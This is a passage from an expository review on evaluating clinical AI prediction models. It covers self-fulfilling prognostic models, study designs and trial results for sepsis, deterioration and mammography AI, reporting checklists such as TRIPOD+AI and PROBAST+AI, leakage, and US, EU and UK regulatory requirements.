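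van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, analyse this problem formally. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it. Their example is a cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients. It builds a model of six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the longest expected survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds it from the patients who would have benefited. They die even sooner, and the AUROC goes up.

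Whether a rise in AUROC after a model is introduced means benefit or harm depends on how doctors treated patients before. Suppose they now use the model to treat only high-risk patients. If nobody got the treatment before, a fall in AUROC means that patients benefited and a rise means that the treatment harmed them. If everybody got it before, low-risk patients no longer get it, so a rise means that the change helped patients and a fall means that it harmed them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues derived these rules for a model with a single yes-or-no predictor and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. Most hospitals treated some patients and not others, so they can't use the change in AUROC this way to tell whether patients benefited. In simulations, some models were harmful even though treatment effects weren't extreme, and the AUROC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1.

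The same paper proves that a model can't be perfectly calibrated both before and after its introduction if it has changed the outcomes it predicts. For each kind of patient, the predicted risk would have to equal the actual risk under both the old treatment and the new one. Those two actual risks would then be equal, so either the treatment stayed the same or changing it made no difference to the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that stays perfectly calibrated is useless for treatment decisions. That goes slightly too far, because a model that lets doctors stop an ineffective treatment would leave the death rate unchanged but spare patients the side effects.

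This feedback mainly affects prognostic models. When clinicians use ADNEX to assess an ovarian tumour, the tumour is already malignant or benign, and later treatment can't change which it was.

### Comparisons without randomisation

To find out whether a model helps, researchers have to compare patients whose doctors use it with similar patients whose doctors don't. The best-known evidence for sepsis alerts instead comes from comparing patients who were all monitored by the same system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five US hospitals, and the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they got antibiotics. Adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest, as Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues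 (2026) recount in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*.

All 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study compares quick responses with slow or missing ones. *Transforming sepsis management* (Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the lack of a control group without TREWS and cites concerns about the exclusion of false alarms and patients already on antibiotics. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts faster when sepsis was obvious or the ward was quiet, and the adjustment can correct only for recorded differences. The study therefore provides good evidence that a prompt response is associated with survival, but weak evidence that the alerts caused it.

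The stethoscope trial allows both analyses and shows how misleading this kind of comparison can be. Patients examined with the device had nearly twice as many new diagnoses of heart failure as patients who weren't, yet the randomised groups didn't differ. Doctors tend to listen to the hearts of people they already suspect of having heart disease. The researchers nevertheless take the higher detection rate as a sign that the device helps when doctors use it properly. StatsChat (2026), a New Zealand statistics blog, argues that the full results are not good evidence of a benefit. The randomised comparison supports the blog's view, although it can't rule out that the device would help if doctors used it more.

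*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) has a similar weakness. It compared 1,409 patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert with 1,497 whose alerts got no such response. About 15 patients (1.06%) in the first group and 31 (2.07%) in the second had a cardiac arrest. A patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before staff responded, may have been counted in the second group. With so few arrests, a handful of such cases would account for much of the difference.

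Before-and-after studies include all eligible patients from both periods, which avoids bias from which patients get a response. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital group, reports that mortality among high-risk patients at its 11 hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after it introduced an early warning system. But mortality can fall for other reasons, as it did when heart surgery improved during the EuroSCORE study. Hospitals that install an alert often train staff and reorganise emergency teams at the same time, and a before-and-after study can't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the alert.

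If alerts go out at a fixed threshold, researchers can compare patients just above and just below it, who should be almost equally ill. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) used this approach for 9,938 patients at one hospital. The alert was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point lower risk of an emergency team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. The estimate applies only to patients near the threshold. Emergency calls may also fall because the alert has already brought a doctor to the bedside, even if the patient gets no better.

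### What randomisation adds and what it costs

| Design | Bias it removes | Bias that remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after | Staff choosing which alerts to act on | Trends and other changes at the same time | Low, since existing records are enough |
| Stepped introduction by ward, in random order | Trends that affect all wards alike | Changes that affect wards differently, and staff who move between wards | A long study with repeated training |
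| Randomising patients | Trends, and systematic differences between patients | Staff treat both groups and may carry over what they learn | Software that hides the output for half the patients |
| Randomising wards or hospitals | Also most carry-over between groups | Chance differences if there are few sites | Many sites and many more patients |

In a stepped introduction, every ward starts without the model, and one or a few wards switch to it every few weeks. If deaths fall throughout the hospital in March, they also fall on the wards that haven't switched yet, so researchers can subtract the trend. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) describes a planned study of this type. The design suits hospitals whose managers have already decided to install a model everywhere, because every ward eventually gets it.

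Randomising individual patients requires the fewest people, but the groups are hard to keep separate. *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) instead randomised visits in clusters on an 85-bed heart ward. It assigned 10,422 visits to beds with or without a display of the patient's risk. The display made no difference to how long patients went without a serious deterioration. But staff moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays, and sicker patients tended to move into them. The analysis excluded the patients who moved, which partly undid the randomisation. The ward also had no set response to a rising score, so the trial provides little evidence about alerts that oblige staff to act.

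Randomising whole wards or hospitals keeps the groups apart better, but patients in the same place resemble one another and add less information. With m patients per site and a correlation of ρ between patients at the same site, a trial needs more patients by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If a trial randomises 74 hospital units with 60,000 patients in total, and the correlation between outcomes within a unit (ρ) is 0.01, clustering reduces the effective sample size by a factor of about 9. The trial is then only as informative as one that randomises 6,600 individual patients. Even without clustering, researchers need about 13,500 patients with sepsis in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sepsis mortality from 10% to 9%.

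LungIMPACT used a simpler method and randomised days. According to its ISRCTN trial registry entry, the software checked X-rays immediately on some days and only later on others. Patients don't choose when to come in based on how the software is being used that day, so the two groups should be alike. This method works for a single X-ray but not for a week-long hospital stay, because the same patient would experience both conditions.

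### What the randomised trials found

Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, found ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients, five of AI and five of other decision software. In eight trials, the software improved some part of the care process, such as how early staff recognised deterioration, but it reduced deaths in only two.

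Some improvements in process are too small to matter much. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes a Thai trial in which sepsis alerts cut the median time to antibiotics from 50 minutes to 46. Azamfirei and colleagues estimate that each hour of delay raises mortality risk by 4% to 7%. At that rate, four minutes would change the risk by less than 0.5% in relative terms, which no feasible trial could detect. In another trial in the same review, with 598 patients, an alert combined with a message to a pharmacist saved 42 minutes. Over 28 days, the median time patients spent alive and out of hospital rose from 22.5 days to 24.1, though the pharmacist may have contributed as much as the alert.

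The clearest success on hospital wards is CONCERN, an early warning system tested in 74 units of two US health systems. According to NEJM Journal Watch, in-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in those without, a difference of one death for every 250 patients. This is a large effect for a warning score, and a second trial elsewhere would make it more convincing. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that the score rises when nurses check a patient more often or at unusual times. The score therefore adds little to what nurses already know, but it alerts doctors to the nurses' concern.

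*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports another successful trial, with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Software read the patients' electrocardiograms and warned physicians about those at high risk of dying. In the group with warnings, 3.6% of patients died within 90 days, significantly fewer than in the group without.

### Mammography, and when accuracy is enough

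The largest of these trials that randomised individuals took place in Swedish breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared AI support with the standard practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram. The software sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas. The results for 105,934 women were:

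| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. They matter because the sensitivity of screening can rise just because it finds more harmless tumours that would never have caused symptoms. If the extra cancers it finds are dangerous, fewer interval cancers should follow. The ratio of interval cancers was 0.88, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.18. This rules out a 20% increase, the limit the researchers had set in advance, but doesn't establish a decrease.

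*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) summarises an interim analysis of 80,033 women in which screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. That is about one extra cancer per 1,000, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers would have been found at the next screening, and some may have been harmless. Reassuringly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue and are more often harmless.

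Gommers and colleagues did not count deaths from breast cancer, and arguably didn't need to. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) notes that mammography screening has already reduced those deaths in many countries. The software changes how radiologists read the images, but a woman with a suspicious result gets the same biopsy and treatment as before. A trial large and long enough to measure deaths would probably finish after the software had become obsolete.

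Evidence of accuracy can therefore be enough when a model replaces an existing test, identifies the same kind of patient, and leads to a treatment that already works for them. ADNEX comes close to meeting these conditions when surgeons use it in place of the older RMI score. Accuracy is not enough for a sepsis alert, even though antibiotics work, because the alert's benefit depends on whether it comes before the doctor has acted and how staff respond to dozens of false alarms. The case for a trial is strongest when doctors would use a model to withhold treatment, because deaths caused by withholding it can make the model look more accurate.

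Not every hospital that adopts a system with good trial results has to repeat the trial. A hospital can instead check the system's accuracy on its own patients and record how often staff respond to alerts and whether they had acted before the alert. Local accuracy is especially uncertain for CONCERN, because nurses' habits in checking patients differ between hospitals.

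## Reproducibility and reporting standards

A hospital can test a published model only if the paper explains how to calculate its predictions. Readers can check the reported accuracy only if they can find out how the researchers arrived at it. People use the word reproducibility for either of these, and also for whether a result would hold in new patients of the same kind:

| What should be possible | What it needs |
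|---|---|
| Rerunning: the same code on the same data gives the same numbers | Code, data, software versions and random seeds |
| Repeating: new patients of the same kind give a similar result | A correct analysis and enough patients |
| Applying: strangers can calculate predictions for their own patients | The complete model, exact definitions of the predictors, and a rule for missing values |

A study can meet one of these standards and fail another. Code with a bug can give the same wrong answer every time, so Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, call a finding reproducible only if the code and data are available and the analysis is correct. Conversely, readers can apply the heart attack model that Riley and colleagues printed in full using only a calculator, without seeing any code.

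*Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) uses slightly different categories. It distinguishes rerunning the analysis from two kinds of replicability. A result is statistically replicable if it holds after a change that shouldn't matter, such as a new random split, and conceptually replicable if it holds under different conditions that the claim still covers.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters to rerun the original analysis. *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (2026) treats rerunning as a precondition for testing anything else. According to *Reproducibility in machine learning for medical imaging* (2022), the original code and data are welcome in a conceptual replication but not required, though the paper must state exactly what it claims and the limits of that claim. The second view seems closer to the truth for external validation, because testers need the model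 but not the records used to develop it. Rerunning becomes important when a test fails and someone has to find out why.

### How often published models meet these standards

Few researchers share enough for others to rerun their work. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) found accessible code for 12.2% of studies that cited TRIPOD or TRIPOD+AI, the main reporting guidelines for prediction models. Many of the repositories lacked documentation, a list of required software or a licence. Researchers who cite a guideline are probably more careful than most, so the percentage for all prediction-model studies is likely to be lower. Whittle and colleagues reviewed 89 external validations of cancer models, of which 4.5% shared code. The figure was 15% in *Using machine learning methods to predict all-cause somatic hospitalizations in adults*.

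Many models are also impossible to apply. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection*, a review of models for tears in the body's main artery, found that studies met 78.7% of the TRIPOD checklist on average. But only 27.5% gave the full model and 37.5% defined the predictors, so a study can score well overall while omitting the model that a tester needs. *Citation and adherence to TRIPOD guidelines by published radiological prognostic models* (Hameed, Dwyer-Hemmings and colleagues, 2025) examined 140 papers from three leading radiology journals. Only 17% offered a worked example, an online calculator or a scoring rule. All 140 presented a new model, and none tested or updated an existing one.

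Counting how many results would hold in new patients of the same kind is harder, because every model would have to be tested on new data. The best available clue is how often reviewers find errors that make results look too good.

### Leakage across research fields

Leakage gives a model information during development or testing that it wouldn't have in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 papers that documented leakage in 17 research fields, affecting 294 studies. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* extends the list, which by May 2024 covered 41 papers, 30 fields and 648 studies. Three medical reviews on the list found errors in 39 of 50 radiology studies (2022), 21 of 24 studies (2021) and 3 of 15 studies (2024).

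These totals don't measure how common leakage is, because Kapoor and Narayanan searched for reports of errors, and a single review of legal research supplies 156 of the 648 studies. They regard their count as a lower bound because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. But their definition of leakage also includes testing a model in one place and making claims about others, which many researchers would call a lack of transportability. One of their examples is the pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues tested in Indiana.

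Kapoor and Narayanan's own case study is a stronger argument for sharing code. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression. Correcting the data leakage in these papers eliminated the advantage. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a similar case in medicine, a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had over 600 citations before anyone found the leak.

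A company can often catch leakage by testing a model on a small part of its live business. Researchers who publish a claim usually can't, so Kapoor and Narayanan propose that they fill in a 21-question "model info sheet" explaining why each kind of leakage is absent. Others can verify the answers only if they can rerun the analysis. Princeton University's *REFORMS* (2024) is a broader checklist for any science that uses machine learning.

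### What the main instruments ask for

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items to report in a paper and 13 to report in its abstract, replacing the TRIPOD checklist of 2015. It doesn't prescribe how to build or test a model, and Collins and colleagues warn against using the checklist to score a study's quality.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is the tool for judging quality. It contains 16 questions about how well the developers built the model and 18 about the risk of bias in the test, meaning a systematic error in the measured performance. The two sets are separate because a sound test gives a trustworthy result even if the model was built carelessly. The questions fall into four domains: participants and data, predictors, outcome, and analysis. A single "no" or "probably no" puts a domain at high risk (*Prediction models for mortality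 in patients with sepsis*). Users rate applicability separately, because a faultless study of teenagers may be irrelevant to a ward for older people.

Further checklists cover other kinds of study. *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* describes CONSORT-AI, and *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* outlines the scope of TRIPOD-LLM.

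| Instrument | Applies to | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Studies that develop or test a prediction model | Complete reporting |
| PROBAST+AI | The same studies, once written up | Judging quality, bias and applicability |
| DECIDE-AI | Early use with clinicians | Reporting on safety and how people work with the system |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials | 11 items on AI, added to the general checklist for trials |
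| TRIPOD-LLM | Studies that develop or test large language models | Complete reporting |

For validation, the most useful TRIPOD+AI items ask authors to:

- explain how they calculated the predictions, and provide the full model or a way to run it;
- justify the number of patients;
- compare the test patients with the development patients;
- give confidence intervals, including for important subgroups, and report any differences they examined between hospitals;
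- describe any recalibration and the performance afterwards.

PROBAST+AI asks whether the predictors were available at the time of prediction, whether the researchers avoided leakage, and whether they measured calibration and net benefit as well as discrimination.

Neither instrument requires an external test. Cabitza and colleagues want leading journals to accept a model only after validation on a large independent dataset, but Collins and colleagues oppose such a rule. Journals could require complete reporting without settling that dispute.

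### Reading an abstract with the checklists

Here is an invented abstract:

> We developed a machine-learning model to predict serious infection after surgery. We took the records of 2,000 patients at our hospital, filled in missing values and selected the 20 most predictive of 600 variables. We then split the patients at random, built the model on 80% and validated it on the other 20%. The AUROC was 0.93. The model is accurate and can help surgeons in any hospital.

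A reader could go through it as follows:

| Question | Instrument | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many patients had the outcome? | TRIPOD+AI | Missing. At an incidence of 4%, the test group would have about 16 infections. |
| Is there a confidence interval? | TRIPOD+AI | Missing. With 16 infections, it would run from about 0.86 to almost 1. |
| Over what period does the model predict infection? | TRIPOD+AI | Missing. It could be three days or three months. |
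| Did the researchers avoid leakage? | PROBAST+AI | No. They chose the variables using all the patients, including the test group. |
| Were the predictors available in time? | PROBAST+AI | Unknown. The 600 variables may include antibiotics given after the operation. |
| Did they measure calibration and net benefit? | PROBAST+AI | Apparently not, though the full paper may report them. |
| Do the patients match the intended use? | PROBAST+AI | Only for this hospital. The claim about "any hospital" has no support. |

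If the authors added the number of infections, the interval, the time period and everything else on the TRIPOD+AI list, the report would be complete, but the study would still be at high risk of bias because of the leakage. If they had instead left out the sentence about selecting variables, readers could not have noticed the fault. Reviewers often face this problem. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older version of PROBAST because so many studies lacked the details that the AI version requires. With the AI version, the ratings would mostly have reflected poor reporting rather than proven bias.

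### Whether checklists have changed practice

The evidence so far is discouraging. Singh (2025), in *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality*, compared 214 abstracts on AI models in orthopaedics from the 18 months before TRIPOD+AI with 308 from the 18 months after it:

| Abstract reports | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Performance measure | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| Number of patients and number with the outcome | 32.7% | 39.9% |
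| Confidence interval or similar | 18.7% | 16.6% |
| Study registration | 0.5% | 1.0% |

None of these changes was statistically significant, and no abstract met all four criteria. But 18 months is a short time, and many of the later authors must have finished their studies before the checklist came out. The data are also compatible with a rise of up to about 16 percentage points in the second row. Singh rated all the abstracts without a second rater to check the judgements.

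Seven years after the original TRIPOD checklist was published, only 6 of the 140 radiology papers cited it. One of the three journals advised authors to consult it, and 4 of its 96 papers did so. In the review of hospitalisation models, the nine studies that reported using TRIPOD scored between 16 and 19 out of 20, generally better than the rest. Careful researchers may be more likely to use a checklist, so their higher scores don't show that the checklist helped.

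Singh wants journals to require a completed checklist with each submission, as do Hameed and colleagues. Singh cites evidence from other guidelines that such requirements work better than endorsement alone. Editors would still have to read what authors submit, because a checklist doesn't guarantee complete reporting. The only radiology paper that included a TRIPOD checklist met 52% of the items, below the median of 57%.

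### Private records and proprietary models

Hospitals often have good reasons not to publish patient records, but researchers can still share their code. Pollard, Sounack and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories*, suggest adding synthetic data so that others can run it. Outsiders can then look for errors and reuse the code, but they can't confirm the published numbers. Sometimes researchers can also release de-identified measurements. *Data-Driven Early Prediction of Cerebral Palsy Using AutoML and interpretable kinematic features* reports a model with public code and de-identified movement data. The children's outcomes became known at least two years after the measurements, so the team couldn't have tuned the model to those outcomes.

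A company may want to keep its model secret to protect its investment. Other researchers then can't rerun the model's development, but they may still be able to test it independently. TRIPOD+AI accepts access through software in place of a published formula, as long as the authors disclose any restrictions. Hospitals tested the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model on their own patients this way, but they needed access to the product and couldn't inspect the development data for leakage.

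### Hosted language models

*Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* points out that large language models running on a company's servers can give different answers to identical input, because they choose each piece of text partly at random. Testers should therefore run each case several times and report how much the answers vary. The company may also change or withdraw the model, after which nobody can rerun the study.

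The training data are a more serious concern, since they may include the test cases. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 70% of unfamiliar cases and every case in its training data. If 30 of 100 test cases were in its training data, it will get 30 + 0.70 × 70 = 79 right. Outsiders usually can't check for this because companies rarely publish their training data. Testers can reduce the risk by using records that have never left the hospital, or cases from after the model's training ended.

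Authors could easily solve one reporting problem by publishing their prompts, the instructions they give the model. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviewed eight studies, and none published its prompts in full. Three didn't describe them at all, and only one cited TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting guideline. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* found similar gaps in 23 studies of kidney medicine.

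### Testing without moving the records

Hospitals can take part in a validation study without sending patient records anywhere:

1. Each hospital converts its records to a common format, with the same tables and codes.
2. The testers write one program that selects the patients, runs the model and measures its performance.
3. Each hospital runs the program on its own computers.
4. It returns only summary results, such as the observed and expected numbers of cases and the AUROC with its standard error.

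The testers can then combine the results in a random-effects meta-analysis. OHDSI, an international research network, maintains the OMOP common data model, a widely used format. OHDSI's *Temporal External Validation and External Validation* (2026) reports a multinational test of four versions of the QRISK cardiovascular model on health care databases.

A common format lets the same code run on data from different hospitals, but it doesn't make the data equivalent. For example, one hospital may measure cholesterol in everyone and another only in patients with heart disease. Both will store the results in the same column, but the model may work differently at each hospital. Conversion can also introduce errors. Very small counts may have to stay private because they could identify a patient.

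Archiving helps when models change. Pollard and colleagues plan to treat a model's trained weights, the numbers it learned, separately from its code, because the files often need separate storage. Researchers can archive a language model themselves if its weights are available to download. With a hosted model, they can only record the exact version, settings and prompts, save the outputs, and hope that the company keeps that version running. Archiving one version doesn't show how its successor will perform, so a hospital that uses a hosted model should ask for notice of any change and keep a private set of test cases for the new version.

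## What regulators and hospitals require before use

Reporting checklists are mostly voluntary, but regulators can keep a model off the market, though only if it counts as a medical device. Many models built into US hospital record systems have never gone through a regulatory review. Epic's sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without one.

### Which models count as medical devices

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such devices. In 2016 Congress exempted software that helps clinicians make decisions, provided it meets four criteria, which the law firms Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), and Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), summarise:

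- It doesn't analyse a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic test or monitor.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record.
- It gives health professionals recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets them review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that flags suspicious chest X-rays fails the first of the four criteria for exemption from FDA device regulation. A short risk formula that shows doctors its predictors and their weights may well meet all four. A sepsis model made of many small decision trees is harder to classify, because a doctor can't easily follow how it reached a score. In 2022 the FDA took the view that software warning of sepsis is a device, partly because staff have no time to check an urgent alert. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, from the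 Congressional Research Service, acknowledges that developers can find it hard to tell whether their software counts as a device.

The current guidance is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced the 2022 version in January. According to Covington, critics of the older version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it imposed conditions not in the statute. Under the new version, the FDA will not enforce device requirements for some software that offers a single recommendation, where only one option is clinically appropriate. Cooley calls the updates incremental, but Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider them more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA did not ask for public comment first. The day after issuing the guidance, the FDA withdrew an older document on the clinical evaluation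 of medical software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. The four statutory criteria are unchanged because only Congress can amend them.

The European Union has no general exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check. Under its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a device if its maker intends it for purposes such as the diagnosis, prediction or prognosis of disease in individual patients. Great Britain's rules derive from older EU law and usually lead to the same answer. For four kinds of model, the result is roughly:

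| Model | United States | EU and Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Software that flags suspicious chest X-rays | Device | Device |
| Short risk formula that shows its predictors and weights | Probably exempt | Device |
| Sepsis alert in a hospital's record system | Device in the FDA's 2022 view, though hospitals use some without clearance | Device |
| Model of missed appointments | Not a device | Not a device |

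Models that hospitals build for themselves also complicate regulation. EU law lets a hospital make devices for its own use under lighter rules if, among other conditions, no product on the market meets its patients' needs equally well. In the US, the former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres build and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he opposes both treating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. Separate rules would fit the case for targeted validation.

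### What FDA clearance proves

A manufacturer can bring a device to the US market by three main routes. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, counted how many of the 691 AI devices authorised by July 2023 had used each:

| Route | Intended for | What the manufacturer has to show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
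| 510(k) | Devices similar to one already on the market | Substantial equivalence to that device | 668 |
| De Novo | New types of device with low to moderate risk | Safety and effectiveness, without a comparison device | 20 |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | Safety and effectiveness, with clinical evidence | 3 |

Substantial equivalence means the new device has the same intended use as an older one, called the predicate, and any technical differences don't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The predicate doesn't have to use AI. Lin and colleagues cite a finding that a third of the AI devices cleared through this route descend from devices that didn't use AI.

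A manufacturer may not need to test a new device on patients' data. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 22.8% of applications reported no clinical testing and relied on similarity to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. Another 68.6% reported an analysis of existing records or images, and 8.6% reported a formal clinical trial.

Equivalence is a comparison, so it is weak evidence of how good either device is. Small losses in performance can also accumulate. Suppose reviewers accept a device whose sensitivity is up to three percentage points below its predicate's. If the first device has a sensitivity of 90%, and each of the next five is three points below the one before it, the last has a sensitivity of 75%. The FDA has no such fixed margin, and many new devices are better than their predicates, but requiring equivalence does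 not by itself prevent a slow decline.

Clearance still has some value for a hospital, because the manufacturer has to state what the device is for, maintain a quality system and report serious incidents. But Hospital B can't learn from clearance what share of its flagged patients will have an infection.

### The FDA's draft guidance and shared principles

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) asks manufacturers to test AI devices on data that are independent of the development data and represent the intended patients, preferably from several sites. It also asks them to check whether the device works similarly well for patients of different race, ethnicity, sex and age. The document covers monitoring after sale and includes an example of a model card, a short summary of what a model does and how well.

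The FDA's guidance on AI was still a draft in October 2026. The agency had put it on a lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is now among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. Even a final version would not be binding. The FDA uses "should" for what it recommends but does not require, and a manufacturer can take another approach that satisfies the law.

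These recommendations would prevent some of the mistakes described earlier, such as testing a model only on data from the hospital that built it and then selling it elsewhere. But a manufacturer could follow them and still publish only an average across all sites, which would hide a failure like the one at Hospital E in the first example.

In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles of Good Machine Learning Practice, and an international forum of device regulators issued its own version in January 2025. The principles include keeping training and test data independent, using data that represent the intended patients, testing how well clinicians perform with the model, and monitoring models in use. They are too general to determine whether, for example, three test sites are enough.

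The FDA is also considering separate expectations for devices that use generative AI. In an August discussion paper, it asked how to assess the risks of these devices, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that a US senator released a draft bill in late October that would give the agency new powers over AI.

### Planning updates in advance

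A hospital may need a model recalibrated, but changing an authorised device can require a new application. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what the effects and risks will be. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final.

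Suppose the supplier of the invented infection model wants to give each hospital its own intercept. Its plan might be:

1. Estimate the new intercept from at least 40 infections at the hospital, which is a year's worth at Hospital B.
2. Test the updated model on later patients, until 40 more infections have occurred.
3. Install the update only if the O:E ratio in the test is between 0.8 and 1.25.

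The supplier could not use this plan to start selling the model for children, because that would be a new intended use. With 40 infections and an incidence of 4%, the standard error of the log O:E ratio is about √(0.96/40) = 0.155, so even a perfectly corrected model would fall outside the limits about 15% of the time. Wider limits would reject fewer good updates but accept more bad ones, so a supplier has to work out these error rates before asking the FDA to approve the limits.

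### The end of federal model cards

For models that the FDA doesn't review, the main federal requirement was disclosure. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give its users 31 facts about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered:

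- who built the tool and who paid for it
- the intended use and patients
- known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how developers validated it and how well it performed
- how they would maintain and monitor it

The California Attorney General (2026) compared this requirement to a nutrition label. Like a nutrition label, it set no minimum standard, so a supplier with a poor result could comply by disclosing the result.

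In December 2025 ONC proposed to drop the model card requirement as part of a wider deregulation that would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the criteria it wanted to remove or reduce were already standard in the market, duplicated other rules or impeded innovation. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that the final rule of 26 October 2026 removes only 14 criteria. The rule still drops the model card requirement, as Pennic (2026) notes in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

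Most of ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* rule (2026) takes effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and the rest takes effect on 1 January 2027. Suppliers may keep publishing model cards, and a large hospital can insist on one before it signs a contract. Small hospitals will probably lose the most, because they have less bargaining power and too few patients to replace the missing results with their own.

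### Duties in the EU and the UK

In the EU, the evidence a device needs depends on its risk class. Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. The software is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any device in class IIa or higher before sale. The manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation and continue to collect evidence afterwards.

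The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds to these duties. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under certain EU laws, including the Medical Device Regulation. This covers most AI devices in class IIa or above. Their manufacturers must manage risks, document the system, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy. They can cover the Act and the Regulation in one assessment and one set of documents.

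Article 10 of the EU AI Act comes close to requiring cohort-level validity. The data used to train and test a high-risk system must take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use it, as far as its purpose requires. A supplier would find it hard to meet this requirement if it tested a model meant for nursing homes only at university hospitals. The Act does not specify how many sites are enough.

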